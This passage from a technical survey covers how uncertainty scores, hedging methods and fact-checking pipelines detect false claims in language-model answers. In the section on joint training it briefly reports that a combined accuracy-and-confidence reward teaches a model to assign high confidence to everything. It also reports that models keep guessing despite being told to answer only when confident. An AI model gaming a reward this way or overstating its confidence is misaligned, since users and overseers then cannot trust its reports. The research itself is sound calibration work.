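A small test of a more capable model also found many consistent errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) put 48 difficult multiple-choice science questions to Claude Opus 4.7, ten times each. The model's average agreement with itself was 0.94, but its most common answer was right on only 58% of the questions. Agreement was 0.8 or higher on 42 questions, and the most common answer must have been wrong on at least 14 of those. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, agreed with itself less but was right slightly more often, at 63%. Agreement is easier to reach with four options than on an open question, so the proportion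 of consistent errors in biographies could be quite different.

### Variety that does no harm

A model asked to name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War may answer "Royalists" half the time and "Parliamentarians" the other half. The entropy of its answers is then 0.69 nats, higher than model B's, although every answer is correct. If a model gives $N$ right answers with equal probability, the entropy is $\ln N$, so it rises with the number of right answers the model can give.

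Samples can agree on the answer to an ambiguous question because the model has settled on one reading, which may not be what the user meant. "Who was president when the war ended?" could refer to many wars, but a model that always assumes the Second World War will answer "Harry Truman" every time.

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) measured both effects with 539 questions, each written in three versions. One version had a single right answer, another had several acceptable answers, and the third left out information needed to answer it. The table gives the average prediction rejection ratio for five models (0 is chance). The last column mixes ambiguous questions with clear ones, and a response to an ambiguous question counts as an error unless it asks for clarification.

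| Score | One right answer | Several right answers | Clear and ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Eigenvalue | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Elicited confidence | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.42 |

The models asked for clarification on at most 3.5% of the ambiguous questions. Newer models had similar problems. With GPT-5.6, the degree score's ratio was 0.62 for single-answer questions, 0.18 when several answers were right and 0.20 with ambiguous questions included. Two of the smaller models sometimes did slightly better when several answers were right. The researchers suggest that these models may know only one of the answers and so repeat it.

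Tomov and colleagues show that no formula based only on a model's answer probabilities can solve this problem. In one of their questions, the model has to name a princess in *Frozen*. They estimated how often each right answer should appear by counting mentions in Wikipedia, which gave 67% for Elsa and 33% for Anna. A model that answers in those proportions has an entropy of 0.63 nats and, by their measure, no error. If the question had been about the younger princess, only "Anna" would be right, and the same probabilities would give an error of 1.1. Any score calculated only from those probabilities would be the same in both cases, even though the errors differ.

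In their tests, semantic entropy ranked questions by error fairly well when there was one right answer, scoring 0.73 to 0.91, where 0.5 is chance. On two sets of questions with several right answers, it scored only 0.52 to 0.59 and 0.57 to 0.67. But this measure of error is stricter than most users need, because a model that always answered "Elsa" would have a very large error even though it would never say anything false.

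Samples can also differ without any of them being wrong. Biographies can mention different true facts, and a re-asked question can have several true answers, as with Katherine Ryan's professions. A difference in precision can also raise the uncertainty score. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some samples said "1998" and others "1 October 1998". Semantic entropy treated these as different answers and wrongly flagged the response.

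### Temperature and post-training

Temperature changes how a model samples answers, but not what it has learned. If we treat each answer as one token, an answer with probability $p_i$ gets a new probability proportional to $p_i^{1/T}$ at temperature $T$. The table shows the resulting entropy in nats for three sets of answer probabilities.

| Probabilities at temperature 1 | $T = 0.5$ | $T = 1$ | $T = 2$ |
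|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 5% | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| 80%, and twenty answers at 1% each | 0.03 | 1.10 | 2.69 |

A system with a threshold of 0.4 would accept the first row at temperature 1 and reject it at temperature 2. The order of the rows can also change. The third row looks more uncertain than the second at temperature 1, but much less uncertain at temperature 0.5. Zhang and colleagues found that LUQ's correlation with factuality also depended on temperature.

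Even the number of stable errors depends on the sampling temperature, which Tan and colleagues set to 0.5. If a model gives a false answer 90% of the time at temperature 1 and the true one otherwise, the chance that 15 samples all repeat the false answer is 21% at that temperature and 83% at 0.5.

Post-training can also make answers more alike. In this stage, developers take a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and train it to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) asked models to write stories and measured how much features such as the setting and the main character's name varied. Instruction-tuned models had much lower semantic entropy than base models, and larger instruction-tuned models usually had lower entropy than smaller ones. Lower entropy in these stories has nothing to do with how much a model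 knows about the world.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared 13 versions of the open model Olmo 3 on 15 tasks. The same training method had different effects on diversity depending on the data used, so the method alone is not enough to predict how far the scores will shift.

The evidence on factual questions is mixed. When Tomov and colleagues tested models on trivia, semantic entropy ranked errors worse after post-training for Gemma 3 12B (0.91 before, 0.76 after) and Qwen2.5 14B (0.87 and 0.73), but slightly better for Llama 3.1 8B (0.80 and 0.84). The researchers used the probability of the right answer to measure error. Post-training changed both that probability and the samples, so the comparison can't separate the two effects.

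Ou and colleagues found that larger open models got lower uncertainty scores from every method they tested. Some of this difference is reasonable, since larger models usually know more. But if post-training has also made their answers less varied, the scores will exaggerate the difference.

### "Just unsupervised clustering"

*Position* (Chen, Da and colleagues, 2026) argues from these failures that the main uncertainty methods for language models are "just unsupervised clustering". Clustering groups items by similarity, without using the right answers. Semantic entropy does this explicitly, and the eigenvalue score does it indirectly, using the mathematics of spectral clustering.

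The paper makes the same claim about P(True), with less support. It shows that Qwen2.5-32B's internal states form separate groups for high and low values of P(True). But the internal states behind any useful true-or-false classifier could separate this way, so the separation doesn't show whether P(True) tracks truth. The paper excludes token-level entropy, comparisons between separately trained models, and classifiers trained on graded answers from its claim.

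One of its three criticisms is that the scores depend too much on settings such as temperature, the number of samples and the threshold for treating answers as equivalent. Chen and colleagues rely on earlier work for this point, while their own data concern disagreement between methods. On one set of science questions, they compared the tenth of questions that each method rated most uncertain. Semantic entropy and the eigenvalue score shared about 24% of these questions, and semantic entropy and P(True) shared about 15%. Random choices would share 10%. The scores therefore shouldn't be treated as interchangeable, but this doesn't show that they are all unreliable, because different methods may detect different errors.

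The researchers also argue that evaluations treat stability as truth. This is partly unfair because AUROC compares scores with graded answers, as they point out when answering an objection. Their stronger argument is that an average can hide stable errors. Suppose 80% of a model's errors vary and 20% repeat, and semantic entropy has the AUROCs from the table above. The overall AUROC is 0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.46 = 0.80, which looks respectable even though the score can't detect the fifth of errors that repeat.

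The remaining criticism is that uncertainty has no ground truth, and that the correctness checks researchers use instead also produce errors. This is a serious problem for open-ended text, but less so for arithmetic or code, where a program can check the answer. The paper recommends testing methods on such tasks first.

Farquhar and colleagues had already addressed part of this criticism in 2024. They proposed semantic entropy to detect "confabulations", their term for false answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They excluded consistent errors learned from bad data and warned that their method doesn't guarantee factuality. They also reported that the method was not particularly sensitive to how they sampled the answers.

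Their tests nevertheless counted every wrong answer, including the consistent ones. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 over 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 0.69 for a classifier on internal states and 0.70 for P(True). The classifier could in principle have detected consistent errors, so its lower score suggests that arbitrary errors made up much of the total. The models were from 2023, and the proportion may have changed since.

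Chen and colleagues reply that users need to know whether an answer is true, and that an accurate measure of the model's confidence doesn't protect them when the model is confident in a false answer. This is a good argument against treating low entropy as a safety guarantee. It is a weaker argument against using entropy to rank answers, because entropy ranks them well above chance on questions with one right answer. The proof by Tomov and colleagues explains why, whereas "just clustering" describes only how the scores are computed.

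### Does expressed doubt avoid the problem?

If a model has learned that Haagensen is Danish, there is no obvious reason to expect it to express doubt when it writes this. Its stated doubt comes from the same training as its samples, so false training data can affect both.

Even so, a model can sometimes recognise an error that it repeats. On stable errors, P(True) reached 0.66, while semantic entropy was no better than chance. The classifier on internal states reached 0.81, but the researchers had trained it on graded examples of stable errors. In an example from Liang and colleagues, a very small model's sampled answers to a mathematics question agreed on a wrong result while its internal state looked uncertain. Among other remedies, Chen and colleagues recommend training a model on graded answers, which might teach it to put such information into words.

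Elicited confidence can also become less reliable when a question has several right answers. On single-answer questions, *Why Don't You Know?* found an AUROC of 0.92 for GPT-4.1's elicited confidence and 0.73 for semantic entropy, though the model made only 28 errors on those questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain. When several answers were right, the two methods performed about equally, at 0.63 and 0.62. GPT-5.4's elicited confidence held up better. Its rejection ratio fell from 0.63 to 0.48, while the degree score's fell from 0.69 to 0.27.

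In these tests, models had to give a number after answering. A hedge in the text can explain the reason for the doubt, which a number can't. A reader who sees "Either faction would be a correct answer" or "I'm not sure which war you mean" knows what to do next, if the model has learned to use such hedges in the right places.

### Checks for each failure

A second model can expose an error that the first model repeats, if the two have learned different things. Tan and colleagues took questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated a false answer and found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them. Llama 3.1 70B is much larger, so part of the difference may be that it had learned more facts.

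They then had a second model read the first model's answer, and trained a classifier on the second model's internal states. Combining this classifier with the original one raised the average AUROC on stable errors from 0.81 to 0.86. Of the four second models compared, a larger model from a different family helped most. The method requires no more samples, only access to both models' internal states and a set of graded answers.

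*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) avoids the need for graded answers by measuring the probability a second model assigns to the first model's answer. If that probability is low, the system can pass the question to a stronger model.

Some methods need only the text of the answers. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, compare how similar one model's answers are to each other with how similar they are to other models' answers. If the similarity is 0.95 within the model and 0.50 across models, the gap of 0.45 is a sign that the model's agreement with itself may be misleading. In tests with five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, adding this gap to the usual score improved the ranking of answers on ten long-form tasks.

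But models that have learned the same misconception will agree on it. A search for Haagensen's birthplace could then correct the error, unless it returns the same false web page. Comparing models also doesn't solve the problem of questions with several right answers. In the tests by Tomov and colleagues, disagreement among three models scored 0.85 to 0.87 on trivia, but only 0.50 to 0.51 on one of the sets of questions with several right answers.

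One can identify harmless variation by checking whether the samples conflict. Haagensen can't have been born in both Rio and Copenhagen, but he could have worked in both theatre and music. Asking the model for a complete list may also help. If it names both Civil War factions every time, then switching between them when asked for only one is harmless.

*Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) automates a similar check by using another model to read the conflicting answers and classify the cause as an unclear question, missing knowledge in the first model, or both. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that adding a signal for ambiguity helps predict errors from uncertainty scores, but its method needs training questions already labelled as ambiguous or clear.

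Sensitivity to temperature is the easiest failure to test for, because the test needs no second model or outside source. One can score the same questions at temperatures of 0.5 and 1 and compare the rankings. If many questions change rank, as in the example with twenty unlikely answers, someone has to grade a sample of the answers to find out which temperature gives the better ranking.

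## Getting a model to express doubt as it writes

A model writing a biography of Haagensen could say "I'm not sure where he was born" instead of naming Copenhagen. Researchers have tried three ways to get models to write like this. They ask for hedges in the prompt, fine-tune the model on answers whose claims have been reworded to express doubt, or use reinforcement learning to reward it when its stated confidence matches the facts.

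### How often current models guess

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a test of 6,000 short, difficult questions that models must answer without searching the web or using other tools. Its hallucination rate measures how often a model guesses when it can't give the right answer:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{declined}}$$

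*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) put the rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Two months earlier, Artificial Analysis (2026) had reported 51% for GPT-6 Astra and 92% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The prompt in the original version of the test tells models to answer only if they are confident. If the current prompt does too, the models made these guesses despite that instruction.

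The hallucination rate doesn't show how many errors a user will see, because that also depends on how often the model answers correctly. In the original tests, GPT-5 at high effort answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%, so about 49% of all its responses were wrong. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered 16% correctly, but its hallucination rate was 26%, so about 22% of its responses were wrong.

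In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both described 38.8% of the test's subjects correctly. Gemma gave false descriptions of 58.7% of the subjects, compared with 30.0% for Llama, because Llama declined to answer far more often.

When a question calls for a long answer, declining to answer withholds the parts the model does know. A model that knows Haagensen's career but not his birthplace should describe his career and express doubt about where he was born.

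### Prompting for hedges

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LoGU* (Long-form Generation with Uncertainty), tested four prompts on two small open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The simplest told the model to express uncertainty about anything unfamiliar. Another added ten example answers, a third paired each example with a bad answer, and the last had the model revise its own draft. These are the results on biographies:

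| Prompt | Mistral: accuracy | Warranted hedges | False claims | Llama: accuracy | Warranted hedges | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No request for hedges | 38.8% | – | 27.9 | 51.9% | – | 20.4 |
| Instruction only | 43.6% | 76.6% | 22.3 | 53.8% | 65.4% | 14.9 |
| Ten examples | 41.7% | 74.8% | 22.8 | 58.7% | 69.1% | 11.7 |
| Good and bad examples | 40.3% | 66.7% | 25.9 | 60.6% | 46.3% | 9.9 |
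| Revising a draft | 38.3% | 57.4% | 27.2 | 51.8% | 40.5% | 18.8 |

Accuracy is the share of the model's unhedged claims that are true. To judge a hedge, the researchers turned it into a direct question, such as "When was the company founded?" They counted the hedge as warranted if the model answered incorrectly and left out hedges that were too vague to test.

The percentages of warranted hedges overstate how well the models chose which claims to hedge. About 61% of Mistral's original claims were false, so hedges placed at random would be warranted roughly 61% of the time, assuming that the model fails direct questions about as often. The hedges Mistral added when revising its drafts were no better than random. The same is true of Llama's hedges with the last two prompts, since 48% of its original claims were false.

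Even so, the paired examples halved Llama's false claims, perhaps because the model learned to leave details out. In the pair printed in the paper's appendix, the good answer contains no hedge and is shorter than the bad one.

Prompted models also tended to hedge in general terms, for example by writing that they had no detailed information about someone's early life. A reader can't tell from this whether to trust the birth date in the next sentence.

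### LoGU: training on reworded claims

Yang and colleagues distinguish two failures. In *uncertainty suppression*, the model states things it doesn't know without any hedge. In *uncertainty misalignment*, it hedges in the wrong places, for example by expressing doubt about a fact it could have stated correctly. They built training data to address both:

1. The model answers a question, and GPT-4o splits the answer into atomic claims.
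2. GPT-4o checks each claim against Wikipedia or search results.
3. GPT-4o rewords false claims as doubt. "Haagensen was born in Copenhagen" becomes "I'm not sure where Haagensen was born".
4. GPT-4o joins the true claims and the hedges into a new answer.

A limit keeps the answers readable. If hedges may make up a share $\alpha$ of the new answer, the number of reworded claims is

$$\min\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,N_{\text{true}},\; N_{\text{false}}\right)$$

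The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.2. With 20 true claims and 15 false ones, only five false claims become hedges. The paper defines the new answer as the true claims plus those five hedges, so the other ten false claims are left out.

The first training stage is ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate the new answers. This addresses suppression. For the second stage, the researchers also make a bad version of each answer, which expresses doubt about true claims and states false ones as facts. They then use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The good version ranks above the original, and the original ranks above the bad version. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the loss is

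$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_w \mid q)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid q)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_l \mid q)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid q)}\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the model after the first stage, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ controls how far $\pi$ can differ from $\pi_0$. The loss starts at 0.69 and falls as the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one.

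The table shows the average Mistral biography before and after training.

| | True claims | False claims | Hedges | Accuracy | Warranted hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.7 | 27.9 | – | 38.8% | – |
| After SFT | 13.6 | 11.4 | 3.8 | 54.5% | 77.1% |
| After SFT and DPO | 12.3 | 6.5 | 6.3 | 65.4% | 80.7% |

This is a much larger gain in accuracy than any prompt achieved. But there were 21 fewer false claims and only six hedges, so the model must have dropped at least 15 false claims without replacing them with hedges. That fits the training data, which leaves out most false claims when an answer contains many. The biographies also lost five true claims. On LongFact, where most claims were already true, the average answer lost 6.6 true claims and only 2.5 false ones.

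Llama's accuracy on biographies rose from 51.9% to 71.4%, but the share of its hedges that were warranted barely rose. It was 70.9% after both stages, compared with 69.1% when the researchers gave the untrained model ten examples. The trained models did hedge more specifically, with dates accounting for 26% of Mistral's hedges and 39% of Llama's.

A model should preferably be trained on its own reworded answers, because another model may make different mistakes. Llama's final accuracy on biographies was 69.2% when it was trained on Mistral's reworded answers, compared with 71.4% when it was trained on its own.

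### LoGU against post-hoc scores

Yang and colleagues also tested whether a post-hoc score could produce equally good hedges. They scored every claim in Mistral's answers with P(True) or semantic entropy, and GPT-4 reworded the 10% of claims with the worst scores to express doubt. The table also shows the highest accuracy possible when hedging 10% of the claims.

| Method | Biographies | LongFact | WildHallu |
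|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 38.8% | 86.2% | 71.5% |
| P(True), worst 10% hedged | 45.1% | 87.4% | 73.8% |
| Semantic entropy, worst 10% hedged | 41.7% | 88.4% | 73.4% |
| Perfect choice of 10% | 43.1% | 95.8% | 79.4% |
| LoGU, both stages | 65.4% | 91.3% | 84.4% |

(WildHallu is a set of questions about people, places and things that came up in real conversations with chatbots.)

The 10% limit on hedging largely determines the result on biographies. Out of 1,000 claims, 388 are true and 612 are false. If all 100 hedges fall on false claims, 388 of the remaining 900 claims (43.1%) are true. Even with a perfect uncertainty score, matching LoGU's 65.4% would require hedging about 41% of the claims. The limit also prevents the post-hoc scores from beating LoGU on WildHallu.

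The 45.1% reported for P(True) is above the limit. Reaching it would require hedging at least 14% of the claims, so either GPT-4 changed more than the selected claims or the researchers counted the claims differently afterwards.

Semantic entropy was good at choosing which claims to hedge in the biographies. An accuracy of 41.7% means that about 375 of the 900 unhedged claims were true, so only 13 of the 100 hedged claims were true and the other 87 were false. By the researchers' own measure, 83.1% of its hedges were warranted, slightly more than LoGU's 80.7%, although they state that LoGU did better on both measures for all three datasets.

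LongFact is a fairer test of the post-hoc scores, because a perfect choice of which claims to hedge would have beaten LoGU there. Both scores fell well short of that. Semantic entropy's figures imply that about two-thirds of its hedges there were on true claims. Still, LoGU could also raise its accuracy by leaving claims out, which the post-hoc methods could not do.

The comparison doesn't include LUQ, although Caiqi Zhang and Nigel Collier worked on both LUQ and LoGU. It shows that LoGU beats light hedging based on two older scores, but not how LoGU compares with LUQ-Atomic or with a threshold that results in more hedged claims.

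### Linguistic calibration: training on what a reader would conclude

LoGU's hedges don't distinguish a claim that is probably true from a wild guess. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) train a model to write phrases such as "I estimate a 30% chance" or "I am certain". They judge these phrases by their effect on a reader's predictions.

Suppose someone reads a biography of Haagensen and later has to say where he was born. The reader assigns a probability to each possible answer, based only on the text. The model is linguistically calibrated if such forecasts are calibrated. In the simplest version of the definition, when the reader's favourite answer has a probability of $\beta$, it should be right with that frequency:

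$$\Pr\big(Y = \arg\max_y f(x,z)_y \;\big|\; \max_y f(x,z)_y = \beta\big) = \beta$$

Here $x$ is the question, $z$ is the text, $Y$ is the right answer and $f(x,z)_y$ is the probability the reader gives to answer $y$. The definition works for any wording, because only the reader's forecast counts. A text may therefore be calibrated for one reader but not for another who interprets "fairly sure" differently.

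The base model first writes many paragraphs on the same subject. Another language model then summarises them, stating confidence in each claim based on how often it appears. If 60% of the paragraphs place Haagensen's birth in Rio, the summary might say "I'm about 60% sure he was born in Rio". The researchers then fine-tune the base model to write such summaries directly, without first writing many paragraphs.

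At this point the model would still be confident about an error that it repeats in every sample. Reinforcement learning can correct this because it uses the right answers. The model writes a paragraph, a simulated reader forecasts the answer to a related trivia question, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer:

$$R = \ln f(x,z)_y$$

If the text leads the reader to give Rio 70% and Copenhagen 30%, the reward is −0.36 when Rio is right and −1.20 when Copenhagen is. If the text asserts "Rio" so flatly that the reader gives it 99%, the rewards are −0.01 and −4.61. A model that is right 70% of the time in such cases gets an average reward of −0.61 from the first text and −1.39 from the second, so expressing its doubt earns it more reward.

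Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B this way and compared it with versions trained only for factual accuracy. Forecasts based on the calibrated model's paragraphs had a much lower calibration error and were at least as accurate, whether the readers were people or simulated. The training used only trivia questions, but the improvement carried over to science questions and biographies.

One of the biographies describes Rory Byrne, the car designer whom Llama 3.3 70B had misidentified as an architect. The model trained only for accuracy calls Byrne British without hedging. The calibrated model also calls him British, but with "I believe" in front, and writes that it is "uncertain whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland". Byrne is South African, so both places are wrong, but readers can tell from the hedge that the birthplace is doubtful. The calibrated model also gives 90% confidence to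 the claim that Byrne has won design awards, including the "Loeb Award", though the well-known prize of that name is for business journalism.

Even before reinforcement learning, the model was more accurate on biographies than the one trained for accuracy. The researchers attribute this to its larger share of less precise claims, which are easier to get right. They didn't compare their method with LUQ or similar scores applied to the same text, so their results don't show which approach is better at finding false claims.

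### LoVeC: a number after every sentence

Software can't easily act on a phrase like "I am fairly sure". *LOVEC* (Long-form Verbalized Confidence; Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) has the model add a confidence score, a whole number from 0 to 10, after each sentence. In one answer about stiff person syndrome, an autoimmune disorder, the trained model gave 8 to a correct description of the disease and 2 to the false statement that doctors treat it with antibiotics.

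The model did less well in another of the paper's examples, about *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, a US Supreme Court decision on scientific evidence. It gave 8 to the false statement that the decision assigned the evaluation of expert evidence to a panel of scientific advisors. Three sentences later, it gave 10 to the correct statement that the judge acts as gatekeeper.

The researchers first fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on WildHallu answers tagged with fact-checkers' grades, then trained them further in one of two ways. The DPO version learned from pairs of answers with the same text, one with the grades as scores and the other with random wrong scores. The other version used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to the same question and training makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely.

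The reward compares a sentence's confidence $c$ with its graded correctness $f$, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Leaving aside a small bonus for correct sentences, the published code computes

$$\ell = -\big[f \ln c + (1-f)\ln(1-c)\big], \qquad b = 10\left(1 - \frac{\ell}{6.91}\right), \qquad r = \operatorname{sign}(b)\,|b|^{1.5}$$

The example sentence "Haagensen was born in Copenhagen" is false, so $f = 0$. The last column shows what a true sentence would earn with the same score.

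| Score | $\ell$ if false | $b$ if false | Reward if false | Reward if true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.22 | 9.7 | 30.1 | 21.2 |
| 9 | 2.30 | 6.7 | 17.2 | 30.9 |
| 10 | 13.8 | −10.0 | −31.6 | 31.6 |

A cautious error scores 30.1 points, an error rated 9 for confidence scores 17.2, and an error rated 10 scores −31.6. A rating of 10 corresponds to a confidence of 1, which the code replaces with 0.999999 to keep the logarithm finite. Moving from 9 to 10 adds 0.7 points if the sentence is true and subtracts almost 49 if it is false, so the model should give a 10 only when it is at least about 98.5% sure.

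The severity of the logarithmic reward seems to help. On WildHallu, the calibration error was 2.5 with this reward, 8.7 with one based on the squared gap between confidence and correctness, and 10.8 with one based on the unsquared gap.

### LoVeC against LUQ

The table compares the methods on biographies with Llama 3 8B. The LoVeC models and the fine-tuned model scored fixed text, so they didn't choose what to write. All figures are multiplied by 100, so 64.7 means a correlation of 0.647.

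| Method | Brier score | Calibration error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUQ | 20.0 | 29.5 | 63.8 |
| Prompting for scores, no training | 20.9 | 24.1 | 1.2 |
| Fine-tuning only | 16.6 | 25.8 | 56.0 |
| LoVeC (DPO) | 9.0 | 7.3 | 65.6 |
| LoVeC (GRPO) | 8.5 | 4.2 | 64.7 |

Without training, the model's scores were almost unrelated to factual accuracy. With GRPO, the calibration error was a seventh of LUQ's, but the ranking was hardly better. Ranking on biographies improved more with Gemma 2 9B, where the DPO version scored 75.2 and LUQ scored 69.2.

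The paper reports that both versions of LoVeC beat LUQ on every measure with both models, but its own results include two exceptions. Both are in Gemma's calibration error on fixed text from PopQA, a set of questions about people, films, cities and companies. When the researchers scored single sentences, the error was 18.1 for the GRPO version and 15.1 for LUQ. When they averaged the scores over each answer, it was 13.2 for the DPO version and 11.8 for LUQ.

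The calibration comparison gives LoVeC an advantage, because its models were trained on thousands of graded answers to learn what a confidence score of 7 should mean. LUQ's scores come from an NLI model that wasn't trained on such grades, and LUQ was meant only to rank answers. Recalibrating LUQ with graded answers could greatly reduce its calibration error without changing the rank correlation, but Zhang, Zhu and colleagues don't mention doing this.

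The table allows a rough estimate of the effect. If LUQ's scores are off in the same direction at every level, by 0.295 on average, shifting every score by that amount would lower the Brier score by 0.295². On the table's scale, that is a drop of 8.7 points, from 20.0 to 11.3, which would remove three-quarters of LUQ's disadvantage against GRPO. A fair test would fit the correction on WildHallu, which was used to train LoVeC, and then apply it to biographies.

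But access to grades can't fully explain LoVeC's calibration. The model that was only fine-tuned also learned from the same kind of grades, and its calibration error was still 25.8.

LoVeC took about a twentieth of LUQ's time to answer and score 792 questions, because it writes each answer once and adds only a few tokens per sentence. But it involves training the model first, which requires access to the model's weights. The researchers used about 1,500 hours on A100 graphics processors for the whole project.

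The two methods also seem to detect partly different errors. Averaging LUQ's score with that of LoVeC's DPO version raised the rank correlation by a mean of about five points over LoVeC alone. On Llama's biographies, it rose from 67.4 to 72.5. But the calibration error got worse in four of six tests. On those biographies, it rose from LoVeC's 6.1 to 18.0, almost exactly halfway to LUQ's 29.5, as one would expect if both sets of scores were off in the same direction. Recalibrating LUQ before averaging might therefore keep the better ranking without most of the added error.

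### Training for accuracy and calibration together

LoVeC mainly rewards confidence scores that match whether a sentence is true, so a false sentence with a low score gets almost the same reward as a true one with a high score. A developer may also want fewer false sentences. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, found that a single reward for both goals teaches a model to give high confidence to everything. As the model's answers improve, this becomes the easiest way to raise the reward.

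CURE trains accuracy and confidence separately. Before writing its answer, the model lists atomic claims with a confidence for each. One stage uses DPO on pairs of answers with the same claims but different confidences. The next stage rewards accuracy, without letting that reward change the tokens that express confidence. Each true claim earns 0.4 points and each false one loses 0.6, so including a claim raises the expected score only if the claim is more than 60% likely to be true. The final answer leaves out claims below a confidence threshold and shows the confidence beside the rest.

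On biographies by Llama 3.1 8B, the share of true claims rose from 45.7% to 65.9%, but the confidences did not improve. Calibration error rose from 0.124 for the untrained model to 0.189, and AUROC fell from 0.691 to 0.676. The separate calibration stage had reversed much of the increase in error from earlier training, which had raised it to 0.438.

The results were better on LongFact, where AUROC rose from 0.591 to 0.669, and on FactBench, another set of factual questions, where it rose from 0.541 to 0.667. These figures are still modest. In tests by Bouchard and colleagues, comparing claims with whole samples gave AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.79 on biographies, though with larger models and no training.

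## Deciding which statements are true

Before a test can count high uncertainty about the claim that Haagensen is Danish as correct, the claim must be labeled false. Having people grade tens of thousands of claims is too slow and expensive, so researchers usually use a program called a correctness function. Mistakes in its labels affect every AUROC and calibration error computed from them. FActScore is the most common choice for biographies.

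### How FActScore labels a biography

Min and colleagues began by paying people to check biographies against Wikipedia, at about $4 each. They then automated the work in three steps:

1. *Extract.* A language model splits each sentence into atomic claims.
2. *Retrieve.* A search program picks the five passages from the person's Wikipedia page that best match the claim.
3. *Judge.* A language model reads the passages and decides whether the claim is true or false.

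FActScore assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. These assumptions hold only approximately in practice. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, makes them too.

Extraction determines how much each fact counts. When experts revised the claims that InstructGPT had extracted, they merged claims in 34% of cases and split them in 18%. A biography with eight true facts and four false ones scores 67%. If the extractor states two of the true facts three times each in different words, 12 of the 16 claims are true, and the score rises to 75% although the text is the same.

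A claim can also be true but missing from Wikipedia. The researchers took 30 unsupported claims that ChatGPT had made about little-known people and searched the web for them. Three were true, including one about a memoir by Hibo Wardere. With so few claims checked, the share of all such claims that are true could be anywhere from 2% to 27%.

Some claims are not clearly true or false. Annotators agreed on 88% to 96% of labels, depending on the model. About a fifth of the disagreements were about subjective statements, such as the claim that the actor Chadwick Boseman became a "pioneer". Another fifth were about interpretation, such as whether Boseman, who produced one music video, counts as a producer.

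The judge receives only a few passages, but showing that an actor never appeared in a certain film may require the whole page. In 21 of 30 wrong judgements by ChatGPT, the passages contained no direct evidence either way.

The paper's error rate of less than 2% applies to a model's average score, not to single claims. The table gives results for two automatic judges on biographies written by ChatGPT. People found that Wikipedia supported 58.3% of the claims in these biographies. The F1 scores measure how well each judge finds unsupported claims.

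| Judge | Estimated share supported | F1 for unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B with an extra probability check | 58.7% | 0.71 |
| ChatGPT | 65.1% | 0.80 |

LLaMA wrongly accepts about as many claims as it wrongly rejects, so its average factuality score is almost exactly right. ChatGPT judges individual claims more accurately but accepts too many unsupported ones. LLaMA is therefore the better judge for comparing the factuality of two models. A test of claim-level uncertainty needs ChatGPT's more accurate labels because it uses each label separately.

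The tests of LUQ use one FActScore for each biography. To check these scores, Zhang and colleagues had three computer science graduates grade the sentences of 50 biographies by Yi-34B-Chat on a three-point scale. FActScore's correlation with their grades was 0.88 (95% confidence interval about 0.80 to 0.93). The graduates agreed with one another at a Fleiss' kappa of 0.79, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

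This is good evidence that FActScore can rank one model's biographies. The correlation would probably be lower for GPT-4, whose biographies differ less in accuracy.

### Errors that change the ranking of methods

Sets of short questions usually come with reference answers, so the correctness function only has to compare the model's answer with the reference. Many studies use ROUGE-L, which counts the words that the two texts share in the same order, and treat the answer as correct if the score is above a threshold. Other studies ask a language model whether the two texts mean the same thing.

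It matters which labels are wrong, as well as how many. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) proved this by separating two cases.

In the first case, the label errors are independent of the uncertainty score. Among the answers that really are right, for example, the mislabelled ones have the same range of scores as the others. Let $a$ be the share of answers labelled right that really are right, and $b$ the share of answers labelled wrong that really are wrong. The researchers' formula then simplifies to

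$$\text{measured AUROC} - 0.5 = (a + b - 1)\,(\text{true AUROC} - 0.5)$$

If $a$ and $b$ are both 0.9, a method with a true AUROC of 0.85 gets a measured AUROC of 0.78, and one with 0.75 gets 0.70. Both move towards 0.5, but their order stays the same. The paper calls such estimates "unbiased", which is true of the ranking but not of the AUROCs themselves.

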